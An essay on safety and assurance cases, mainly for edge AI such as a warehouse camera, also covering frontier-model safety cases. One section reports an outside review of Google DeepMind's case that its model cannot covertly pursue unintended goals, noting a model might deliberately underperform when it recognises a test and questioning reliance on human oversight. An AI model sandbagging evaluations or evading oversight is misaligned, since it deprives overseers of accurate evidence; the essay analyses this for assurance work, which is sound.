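Few real safety cases are public, so it is hard to know which weaknesses are most common. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument, into seven broad categories. It draws on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and some of those arguments came from the researchers' own work on small drones. The researchers often found papers that contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters, and had to exclude them. The taxonomy can help a reviewer think of objections, but it covers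 only the doubts that authors chose to publish, and the worst weaknesses may be in cases whose authors published none.

### The shortage of experiments

None of this shows whether people make better decisions with a safety case than without one. Controlled experiments could show this, but they are scarce. Diemert and colleagues say there are relatively few empirical studies of assurance cases in general. Companies keep their cases confidential, so most researchers rely on interviews and questionnaires, as did all five earlier studies that Diemert and colleagues compare with their own. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments to check whether methods of assessing confidence work. Graydon and Holloway found only one experiment on such methods, with 31 students.

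A basic experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in a system's test reports and design documents and give them to two groups of reviewers. One group would also get a safety case that links the documents to claims. The researchers would count how many reviewers in each group noticed the flaw. A similar experiment could compare a diagram with ordinary text.

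Finding enough reviewers would be harder. Suppose half of them notice the flaw without a safety case and 70% notice it with one. The researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly ten times as many people as Diemert and colleagues interviewed, and each would have to spend hours or days reading. Having each reviewer look at several systems would reduce the number needed. But the experiment would still cover only flaws the researchers had thought of, and a safety case might help less with unexpected ones.

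Until someone runs such experiments, the argument for safety cases rests mainly on the judgement of experienced people and their use in demanding industries. Those industries also have strict regulators, trained staff and long experience of accidents, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contribute to safety.

### Language models as reviewers

If expert reviewers are hard to find for an experiment, they are also hard to find for real safety cases. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a warning that reviewers who have to search through that much material to find the argument may check only how it is presented.

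Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They gave four models the cases for a messaging server, a pain-relief pump, a lane management system and part of a driverless car. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether it uses the notation correctly, whether it is complete and clear, and whether it is convincing. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and repeated each review five times, which produced 960 reviews.

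Each model graded the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). One of the researchers then rated how informative each review was, also with 1 as the best score. The table gives averages over the four criteria. The detailed prompt contained instructions to identify each issue, describe it and suggest an improvement, as well as an example of a human review.

| Model | Grade for the assurance cases, detailed prompt | Informativeness, simple prompt | Informativeness, detailed prompt |
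|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The detailed prompt made a large difference, partly because it specified exactly the qualities that earned high ratings. An informative review explains its objections well, but they can still be wrong, and there was no agreed list of the real flaws to check them against.

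The average grades are similar, but the models disagreed about individual reviews. Yu and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. If two models would agree a third of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.15 means they agreed only about 43% of the time. Kappa exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because it treats grades of 2 and 3 as being as far apart as grades of 1 and 5. It also tends to be low when the cases are of similar quality, because there are then few real differences for the grades to reflect. Still, the maker of the warehouse camera shouldn't rely on a grade from a single model of this kind.

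The individual comments were more useful. The pump's safety case included the goal that "overinfusion", or giving too much of the drug, is mitigated, but had no evidence or argument to support it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. However, all four models sometimes invented things, such as elements that weren't in the case. They also failed to list every duplicated label when told to, which an ordinary program can do perfectly.

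Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. They tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But a reviewer who has only the text of a safety case can't notice a missing hazard unless they already know about it from elsewhere. A better model may know more about pumps or warehouses in general, but someone would still need to tell it about the details of a particular site, such as a dark corner by the loading dock.

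### A template for arguing that a model is incapable

Since 2024, companies that build large general-purpose AI models have also taken an interest in safety cases. The simplest argument is that a model can't cause a certain harm, even without safeguards. A maker of warehouse vehicles could similarly argue that a vehicle is too light and slow to hurt anyone, and then it wouldn't need to prove that the camera works.

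Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply this to cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Their template uses CAE notation and has these steps:

1. The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developers divide this into conventional attacks and novel ones that AI might make possible.
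3. For conventional attacks, they describe specific ways in which the model could do harm. Each consists of an attacker, a method and a target, for example a technical non-expert who uses the model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. They choose practice tasks that represent the necessary skills, such as competitions in which the contestant has to break into a test system.
5. They measure how well the model performs, either alone or with people using it, and compare the results with the ability of a more skilled attacker.

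Each step down needs a reason to believe the lower claim can stand in for the higher one. For example, failing the practice tasks matters only if those tasks represent real attacks. The template puts such conditions into side claims.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest ways to do harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This assumes that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for a model as for a person. A model may fail at tasks a beginner finds easy and succeed at harder ones, so developers would need evidence for the assumption.

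The template sets no numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet calculate such a risk reliably, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence has. They call the template a proof of concept and don't think a full safety case for a frontier model is currently feasible. The UK institute (AISI) adds that a full case would also need arguments about the organisation, such as whether it has a good safety culture and suitably trained staff.

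An inability argument also stops working once the model becomes capable. In August 2024, AISI wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough. For cyberattacks, at least one developer can no longer rely on such arguments. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards work, which is much harder than arguing that it doesn't need any.

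### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The top claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The first premise is that the model would need both an understanding of its own situation and stealth comparable to that of the most skilled people to cause such harm. The second is that it lacks at least one of these.

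In 2026, six outsiders examined DeepMind's safety case for Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months across the group. Bloomfield, who co-developed the Assurance 2.0 framework they used, helped choose the method. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

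The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then worked out what it covered, built their own model of the system and listed ways it could cause harm. After checking the logic, they looked for counterexamples to the premises and judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original. The table shows some of their objections.

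| Part of the safety case | Objection |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It is unclear whether the company used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research |
| Top claim | The case does not define "severe harm" |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| Duration | The case does not specify what would make it invalid, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities it says are missing |
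| Test results | They give moderate support to claims about the tests themselves, but only weak support to claims about real use |
| Remaining doubts | The company lists defeaters but does not explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |

The most substantial objection is to the first premise, which Google DeepMind supported by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

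The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The outage is a good reason to doubt the premise that severe harm requires stealth, even though a defender could object that both events were accidents and the safety case is about deliberate harm.

The counter-cases challenged the use of test results to show that a dangerous ability is absent, partly because a model might deliberately do badly when it recognises a test. They also challenged the reliance on human oversight and the lack of evidence about the company's processes and organisation, the same gap that AISI acknowledged in the inability template.

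Some of the objections may apply to what Google DeepMind published rather than what it did. The reviewers had little contact with the company and saw no hazard analysis, but they couldn't rule out that one existed. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if the case was only research. They praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and considered its gaps typical of the field.

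The review supports the idea that outsiders can find important problems in a safety case that its authors considered sound. However, it took four person-months to produce one round of objections, with no chance to examine a revised case, and AI companies often want to release models quickly. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing the rest. The two people who formally weighed the evidence found that doing so helped them organise their thinking, but said the results were not directly useful.

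### The criticism from established safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues make a more general criticism of safety cases for frontier models. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system is retired. They identify hazards first, then change the design to reduce the risk. Frontier AI researchers, by contrast, mostly write a safety case for a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests didn't reveal dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because they didn't crash during tests.

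They think this weakens the reason for using safety cases at all. Advocates of frontier safety cases often point out that nuclear power, aviation and other industries use them. If the new safety cases leave out most of what those industries do, the industries' experience gives little support for adopting them. This is a strong argument, although that experience is hard to interpret without experiments, and the Nimrod aircraft's safety case shows that established industries can also produce safety that exists only on paper.

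One of their examples is the inability template's claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, which rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for new kinds of attack, update the safety case and respond. Such plans might limit the damage from a novel attack, but they don't show that the model can't contribute to one. An explicit argument would have made this gap easier to notice.

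Goemans and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They say that decisions before deployment, such as whether to train a model, also need assurance, and that the older literature does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. So the disagreement is mainly about how much of that literature transfers. Developers of any system should be able to list hazards early and record why they chose certain training data. It is less clear how they could design a hazard out of a large model, because they can't predict the effect of a training decision as well as an aircraft engineer can predict the effect of a thicker wing.

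The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Feakins and colleagues, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In practice, this depends on whether the people writing the safety case would report evidence against it, which is also Leveson's concern.

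### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to models still in training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable.

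According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require someone outside the team that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs immediately.

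This answers some of the criticisms. The safety case covers training as well as release, it can become invalid, and the dissenting report directly addresses confirmation bias. The veto also ties the document to a decision. In the interview study, only 6 of the 19 practitioners had tied their assessments of confidence to a decision.

However, the dissenter and the leaders with a veto work for OpenAI, and may share its assumptions and its interest in finishing the model. Auditors and internal oversight bodies are supposed to have access to the safety case, which could help if they have the time and independence that the Nimrod's adviser lacked. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there was no record yet of how often dissenting reports changed plans or leaders used the veto.

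## What edge AI studies offer as evidence, and why safety cases are rare among them

Google DeepMind published a safety case for a large model, which outsiders could read and criticise. Comparable documents for AI on small devices seem hard to find. No published review appears to count them, so their rarity is inferred from reviews that counted other things.

### How researchers evaluate edge AI

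Balasubramanian's map of 1,794 studies of cloud and edge systems includes 64 on edge AI. The table sorts these 64 by the strongest evaluation that each abstract mentions.

| Strongest evaluation | Edge AI studies | Share of the 47 with a clear setting | Same share for all topics in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation or mathematical model | 16 | 34% | 18% |
| Prototype or testbed | 25 | 53% | 66% |
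| Data from real use | 4 | 9% | 11% |
| Deployment in real use | 2 | 4% | 5% |
| Unclear from the abstract | 17 | – | – |

About 13% of the edge AI studies with a clear setting have evidence from real use, compared with 16% for all topics. That gap is too small to mean much, since one more study would have raised the edge AI share to 15%. The difference is larger for simulation, which is about twice as common in edge AI as across all topics.

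One of the two deployments made an AI-explanation service 38% faster. The other, described in a post-mortem, was a camera system meant to scare off wild animals, and it ran out of energy within 24 hours. Its solar and optical design failed in fog and condensation, and animals it was not meant for kept triggering it, so its graphics processor never idled. Measuring the network's accuracy would not have revealed any of these problems.

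The counts are rough because Balasubramanian, the only author, worked from abstracts, and no second person checked the coding for consistency. The database search also found only 21 of the 62 eligible papers that an earlier search had found.

The map also can't show how many edge AI papers contain a safety case. It includes only papers that report a simulation, an experiment, data from real use or a deployment, so it leaves out any that only set out a safety argument. Edge AI papers also had to have a listed word in the title, such as "reliability", "robustness" or "failure", and the list did not include "safety" or "assurance". The paper on SMIRK, the emergency-braking system with a complete public safety case, has none of the listed words in its title, so this search would have missed it.

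Balasubramanian also left out research on hardware faults in neural-network accelerators. There is enough of it to have its own review, *Resilience of deep learning applications* by Bolchini, Cassano and Miele. The maker of the warehouse camera would find more about flipped bits in that review than in the 64 edge AI studies.

### Evidence in papers about safety cases

Lee and colleagues searched four digital libraries for terms such as "safety argument" and "goal structuring notation", together with terms for AI, autonomous systems or software. They found 1,235 papers, and another 1,877 by following references. At least two researchers checked each selection decision. After screening and quality scoring, 112 studies published up to August 2025 remained.

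The table shows how many of these studies explicitly use each family of evidence. A study can appear in several rows.

| Evidence family | Studies |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 42 |
| Model-based | 20 |
| Expert-derived | 18 |
| Operational | 17 |
| Formal | 14 |
| Comparative | 8 |
| Mechanistic | 6 |

The largest family appears in only 38% of the studies. Many of the others probably discuss how to build an argument rather than assess a particular system. A few are not about AI, but Lee and colleagues kept them because later work relies on the principles they set out.

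Lee and colleagues found three common shortcomings. Many papers claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. Showing that the warehouse camera misses fewer people than last year's model doesn't show that it is safe if nobody knows how many last year's model missed. Many papers also don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence has to be, or which claim each piece of it supports.

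The third shortcoming is that at most 10% of the studies, or 11 papers, connect their claims to monitoring and to decisions after release. Since 17 papers use operational data, some of them do so without specifying what should happen if the data get worse.

Comparing these percentages with Balasubramanian's would be misleading because one review selected papers that had evaluations and the other selected papers that discussed structured arguments. Together, the reviews suggest that edge AI studies often report measurements without building an argument from them, and that safety cases often lack a clear threshold for success.

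### Older reviews of edge and fog computing

Neglect of safety seems to predate most edge AI. In *Dependable Fog Computing* (2019), Bakhshi, Rodriguez-Navas and Hansson reviewed research on fog computing, which uses machines between the device and the cloud. They narrowed 7,242 search results to 27 papers about dependability. More than 87% of these had experiments or simulations, but only three (11%) dealt with safety. Formal verification was less common than in other fields, probably because few of the researchers were interested in safety.

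Bakhshi and colleagues read in full 68 papers that had seemed relevant from their abstracts. They found that some used "reliability" or "safety" loosely to mean performance or accuracy, while others stressed the importance of these properties but did nothing to address them. Any count that relies on abstracts, including Balasubramanian's, may therefore overstate how concerned the field is with dependability.

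*Edge computing for cyber-physical systems* (Gaspar Sánchez, Jörgensen and colleagues, 2021) mapped 224 studies of edge computing in systems such as vehicles, factories and power grids. Of these, 48% addressed none of safety, security or predictable timing. Safety was the least common of the three. The published percentages imply that about 9% of the studies, or roughly 20, addressed it, though many more mentioned critical applications. Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues point out that edge computing began with less critical uses and its researchers have had less contact with critical ones. Two-thirds of the studies did not mention AI, so the findings reflect practice in the field edge AI grew out of more than practice in edge AI itself.

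### Who requires a safety case

The simplest explanation for why safety cases are rare in edge AI is that nobody asks developers for them. As of December 2026, no law appears to require one for edge AI in general, and what a developer has to produce depends on the industry.

| Rule | Covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety case regulations (law) | Oil and gas installations at sea | A safety case that the regulator has accepted |
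| EN 50129 (standard) | Railway signalling | A safety case |
| ISO 26262 (standard) | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | A safety case, among other documents |
| UL 4600 (standard) | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | A safety case, at the centre of the whole assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (specification) | AI in road vehicles | Evidence for an argument that the system is safe |
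| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 (German application rule) | Autonomous systems, including machinery | An assurance case for safety and other aspects of trustworthiness |
| EU Machinery Directive (law) | Machinery, including warehouse vehicles | A risk assessment and technical file, but no safety case by name |
| EU AI Act (law) | High-risk AI systems, among others | Risk management and technical documentation, but no safety case by name |

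Standards are voluntary in principle, though a customer can require one by contract. A new EU regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, and it doesn't require a safety case by name either.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that the car industry already used assurance cases heavily, while manufacturing, mining and agriculture almost completely neglected them in practice and in standards. This fits quite well with the explanation that safety cases are rare where standards don't require them. But the paper also suggests that machinery is usually less dangerous and less complex than cars, and that its makers have had less need of AI for safety functions. Each of these differences could explain both why no standard requires a safety case and why nobody writes one.

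The usual standards for machinery also give makers a reason to keep AI out of safety functions. Engineers rate the risk, derive a safety integrity level from it and choose measures from a table for that level. The tables are meant for software that programmers write line by line. At the highest level, a safety function may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and sometimes in at most 1 in 100,000. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical trained classifiers between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. A maker who wants a certificate will probably buy a conventional laser scanner to detect people and sell the AI camera as an extra, so that the camera doesn't need a safety case.

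People sometimes write assurance cases without a regulator. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes one for a website where students practised programming. The owner, a developer, an operator and an instructor shared the document and challenged one another's claims. For example, the operator objected that the developer had no backups of students' work. Over 40 revisions, the case grew from 4 elements to 134. However, Kuramitsu owned the service and ran the project as research, so this example doesn't show that a busy company would do the same.

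Developers of large AI models are another partial exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but it describes adoption as limited and inconsistent. Edge AI is therefore not the only area of AI where safety cases are rare.

Lack of demand is a good explanation for why companies rarely write safety cases. It is a weaker explanation for why academic papers rarely include them, because no regulator asks university researchers for a safety case in any field, and the SMIRK paper presents one anyway.

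Adler and Klaes speculate that lawmakers don't require assurance cases because a law that did so without further detail might be too vague, and two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same case. They suggest that a law could fix the first few steps of the argument and leave the rest to the maker. For warehouse vehicles, it might set a maximum collision rate and let each maker show how its sensors and brakes keep the vehicles within that limit.

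### What researchers measure

Edge AI researchers may also leave out safety cases because their field rewards other results. The systematic review *Edge AI* describes the field's goal as making data processing efficient and fast while keeping data confidential and intact. Sen and Dasgupta define trustworthy edge AI as a combination of security, privacy and resilience. Neither includes harm to bystanders as a separate element.

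Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues found that researchers who study how to allocate computing resources mostly try to reduce delay and energy use. But only 9% of all the studies in their review considered energy efficiency, about the same share as considered safety. Energy was therefore not a main concern in edge computing as a whole, at least until 2020.

These reviews count what authors reported, so they can't show whether journals would have rejected a paper with a safety argument, or whether anyone had submitted one. Length is probably an obstacle, since SMIRK's safety case needed 34 artefacts and many conference papers are limited to about ten pages.

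In an abstract, "98.7% accuracy at 30 frames per second" also sounds better than a more careful claim such as "fewer than 1 person missed in 100 encounters, indoors, with 95% confidence". A warehouse manager could do more with the careful claim, but a reviewer who compares papers by accuracy might prefer the first.

### Components that can't hurt anyone yet

A safety case starts from a hazard, and a neural network's hazards depend on how it is used. The same person detector could count visitors to a museum or stop a vehicle. Missing someone would put the museum's count off by one, but could cause the vehicle to hit that person. A researcher who finds a faster way to run such networks can't list the hazards of every possible use.

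This probably accounts for a large share of edge AI papers. Only 15 of Balasubramanian's 64 edge AI studies mention running AI on the end device. Many edge AI products don't need a safety case anyway. A smart speaker that wakes up at the wrong word, for example, annoys its owner but doesn't hurt them.

Robots are a useful test because a robot that moves among people poses obvious hazards. Balasubramanian's map has 72 studies of robots and other physical AI that rely on edge or cloud computers. Reliability was secondary in 52 of them. Of the 35 with a clear setting, one used data from real use, and none reported a deployment. The map can't show whether any of these papers contained a safety case, but it suggests that the risk of colliding with a person doesn't by itself lead researchers to focus on dependability.

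A component's supplier can still write an assurance case about one of its properties. For the camera's network, the claim might be that the 8-bit version makes the same decision as the 32-bit original on at least 99.9% of images within stated limits of brightness and blur. Similarly, ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a car part for an assumed use, and the carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle.

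### Cost, skills and frequent updates

Nair and de la Vara count safety assurance and certification among the most expensive and time-consuming tasks in developing safety-critical systems. The cost per device depends heavily on how many the maker sells. If a safety case costs €150,000, it adds €1.50 to each of 100,000 doorbells but €300 to each of 500 warehouse vehicles, which need it more.

People qualified to write a safety case are also hard to find. Adler and Klaes say that safety engineers and data scientists are both in short supply, and that people with a deep background in both fields are extremely rare. They admit that a checklist takes less thought than a case and can be quicker and cheaper. But training people to write the case was not a problem in Kuramitsu's project, perhaps because a case for a teaching website involves no hazard analysis and little statistics.

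Even a maker that can pay for a safety case may not know whether an assessor will accept it. *Insides to trustworthy AI based embedded systems*, which draws on a workshop of dependability experts, concludes that assuring dependability remains an open problem with no common solution.

Frequent changes make these problems worse. If the maker offers the camera with a choice of three processors and two image sensors, and updates the software four times a year, it has 24 versions to assure each year. At 7,600 staged encounters per version, that is 182,400 encounters a year. Five test vehicles, each completing 200 a day, would need about half a year to run them.

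Cars also come in many variants and receive updates, but carmakers still write safety cases. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a review of research on rapid updates in automated driving, treats safety as a condition that developers have to meet before they speed up updates. Updates make a safety case more work to maintain, but they are a weak explanation for not having one. The accuracy figures in a paper go out of date just as quickly as a safety case, and readers are less likely to notice.

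### Safety cases under other names

Some safety cases for edge AI probably exist where a search for "edge AI" won't find them. A car's pedestrian detector runs on a computer in the car, so it is edge AI, but its engineers would call it driver assistance. The software in an insulin pump is more likely to appear under medical devices. Most companies also keep their safety cases confidential. Adler and Klaes know from their projects with the car industry that carmakers use safety cases.

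Some work labelled as edge AI does cover assurance cases. *Edge AI Systems Verification and Validation* (2025), a book chapter by researchers from several institutes and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, includes them in its framework for checking edge AI systems.

Safety cases probably seem rare in edge AI mainly because demand for them is low and because papers about them carry other labels. Carmakers also face high costs, a shortage of skilled people and frequent updates, yet they write safety cases. The main differences between carmakers and warehouse suppliers are that carmakers' standards require a case and their papers carry a different label. Carmakers also sell far more vehicles, so cost may still explain part of the difference.

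Researchers could check how rare safety cases are in a few months by reading a random sample of 300 edge AI papers in full. For each paper, they would record whether it names a hazard, makes a claim with a limit, and argues from evidence to that claim. If none of the 300 did all three, the share among all such papers would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Comparing these papers with a second sample, on perception in cars, would show how much the result depends on the label "edge AI". Neither sample would include confidential safety cases.

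### Modular cases from suppliers

Adler and Klaes propose dividing the work by having each supplier write a module of the safety case. A module lists what the component guarantees and what it requires from its surroundings. The companies then check that something else in the system guarantees that each requirement is met.

Their own example, which is similar to the warehouse camera, is a component that uses an infrared camera to report whether a worker is in a certain area. It works only if the worker's body heat is detectable through their clothes. No other component can guarantee that, so the condition becomes a limit on the intended use, and the workplace may have to restrict what people wear.

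For the warehouse vehicle, the modules might look like this:

| Module | Guarantees | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Image sensor, from its supplier | 30 images a second, within a stated noise limit | Enough light and a clean lens |
| Camera, from its maker | An answer within 100 milliseconds and fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 encounters | 30 images a second within that noise limit, and a correctly aligned mount |
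| Vehicle, from its manufacturer | A correctly aligned mount, and a stop in time for anyone whom the camera detects 3.2 metres away | An answer within 100 milliseconds, and a dry floor |
| Warehouse, from its operator | Enough light, a clean lens and a dry floor | A stop before contact |

In this arrangement, the operator has to keep the floor dry. The wet floor was an open question in the camera's own safety case and could easily have remained one.

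A digital dependability identity is a machine-readable version of such a module. It contains the assurance case and links it to the models it is based on, such as the hazard analysis and the system's design. Suppose the sensor supplier releases a cheaper version that delivers only 25 images a second. Software could compare the new guarantee with the camera's demand and report the mismatch before anyone installs the sensor. If the new sensor also sharpened its images in a way that confused the network, the software might miss the problem, because it can only check demands that someone has written down.

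Trade secrets also limit the method. A supplier can publish the guarantees and withhold the reasoning behind them. But Adler and Klaes warn that organisations know different things and so find different flaws in an argument. For example, the vehicle's manufacturer might know that metal shelves reflect headlights into the lens, but it can't object to a test plan it has never seen.

Modules also don't combine neatly when they fail for the same reason, as the camera and the laser scanner might with black coats.

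### Cases that change with live data

Engineers can keep a case up to date by attaching safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim or assumption remains true in use. UL 4600 includes them, and Adler and Klaes see no reason why machinery makers couldn't use them too.

For example, the maker might assume that 1 encounter in 10,000 happens in the dark. The fleet has 40,000 encounters a day, so its light sensors should record about 4 dark encounters daily. If the maker investigates any day with 10 or more, it would investigate by chance alone on about 0.8% of days, or about three times a year. If the true rate doubled, about 28% of days would have 10 or more, so the maker would usually notice within a week. This assumes that dark encounters are independent, which they aren't when a power cut darkens a whole building.

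A dashboard could show the same number, but a safety case also shows which claims depend on it and therefore what has to happen next. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that even leading AI companies often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

The server for Kuramitsu's website crashed during a class, and the operator needed three weeks to find out why. The case had assumed that 100 students would work from home, with at most 5 online at once, but 40 students in a classroom had logged on together. Nobody had tested the case's other claim, that the service could add servers as traffic grew, and no reviewer had objected to it. An indicator that counted simultaneous users would have shown that the assumption was wrong as soon as a class logged on.

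The structure of a case also shows which evidence the maker can keep after a deliberate change. The table applies this to the full safety case for the warehouse camera.

| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that probably stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| New weights in the same network | Staged encounters and bit-flip tests | The bound on running time, the proof about the braking monitor and the estimate of unusual encounters |
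| New processor | The bound on running time, the bit-flip tests and a replay of recorded encounters | The estimate of unusual encounters and the stopping distance, if the delay stays within its limit |
| New image sensor | Staged encounters | The proof about the braking monitor and the bit-flip rate |
| Another warehouse | The estimate of unusual encounters, the braking tests and a check that the staged encounters resemble the new site | The bound on running time and the bit-flip tests |

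New weights shouldn't change the running time, because the processor does the same arithmetic on different numbers. That saves some work, but the staged encounters are the most expensive part, and most of these changes affect them. A live case therefore only reduces the cost of updates.

Some researchers want the system to evaluate its own assurance case while it runs. In 2022, Adler and Klaes considered many of the methods for this too immature to include in their proposal. A program can easily recalculate a miss rate every night, but it is much harder to automatically detect that the argument no longer makes sense, for example because the warehouse has started to admit visitors with children.

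### A one-page case for the warehouse camera

Adler and Klaes recommend two steps before anyone argues that a neural network is safe. The maker should show that conventional software couldn't reasonably do the job, and should then limit the harm a wrong output can cause. For the warehouse vehicle, that means relying more on the laser scanner and less on the camera.

The full case allowed the camera to miss 1 person in 1,000 and the scanner to miss 1 in 100 of the people the camera missed. The vehicle is just as safe if the camera may miss 1 in 100 and the scanner misses 1 in 1,000 of those. The camera then needs only about 320 staged encounters without a miss instead of about 7,500, with the same allowances for wrong records and unusual encounters. One vehicle can complete them in two days. The reduction is so large because these allowances take up more than half of the stricter target but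 only 6% of the looser one.

The smallest useful case would then fit on one page:

- Hazard: The vehicle keeps moving towards a person in its path.
- Claim: In use, the camera misses a person in fewer than 1 encounter in 100.
- Conditions: One named warehouse, indoors, with the normal lights on and people at walking pace, upright and at least half visible.
- Version: The digital fingerprint of the network file, and the models of the processor, image sensor and lens.
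- Evidence: The complete vehicle went through 320 staged encounters without a miss, with varied people, clothes and aisles.
- Argument: The staged encounters resemble real ones. The tests used the whole vehicle, so they counted late answers and rounding errors as misses. The limit includes allowances for wrong records and for encounters outside the conditions.
- Known doubts: Only 16 of the encounters involved a half-hidden person, so the camera could miss up to 17% of such people.
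- Expiry: The case lapses when any part of the version changes, or when the scanner finds more camera misses than the claim allows. A named person then has to take the vehicle out of service.

This page leaves out the proofs about small changes to pixels because they don't lower the limit on misses. It also leaves out the bit-flip tests because memory faults added at most 0.4 misses per 100,000 encounters in the full case, far below the new limit of 1,000. The doubt about half-hidden people is more serious. The maker would need about 300 encounters with half-hidden people alone, without a miss, to bring that 17% down to 1%.

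The page also depends on the claim about the scanner, which needs its own case. To test that claim directly, the maker would have to find about 3,000 people whom the camera misses. With 1 miss in 100 encounters, this takes roughly 300,000 encounters, or about four years for a single vehicle at 200 a day. The full case needs only about 300 such people, but its better camera misses people less often, so finding them takes just as many encounters. Before the first sale, the maker would therefore have to work out what kinds of people the camera tends to miss, such as people in dark coats, and test the scanner on them in staged encounters.

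An edge AI researcher without a vehicle could fill in much of the same page. They would name the property they tested instead of the hazard, such as agreement between the 8-bit network and the original. They usually already know the version, the test conditions and the results. They would have to add a limit they are willing to defend, why the results support it, and the remaining doubts.
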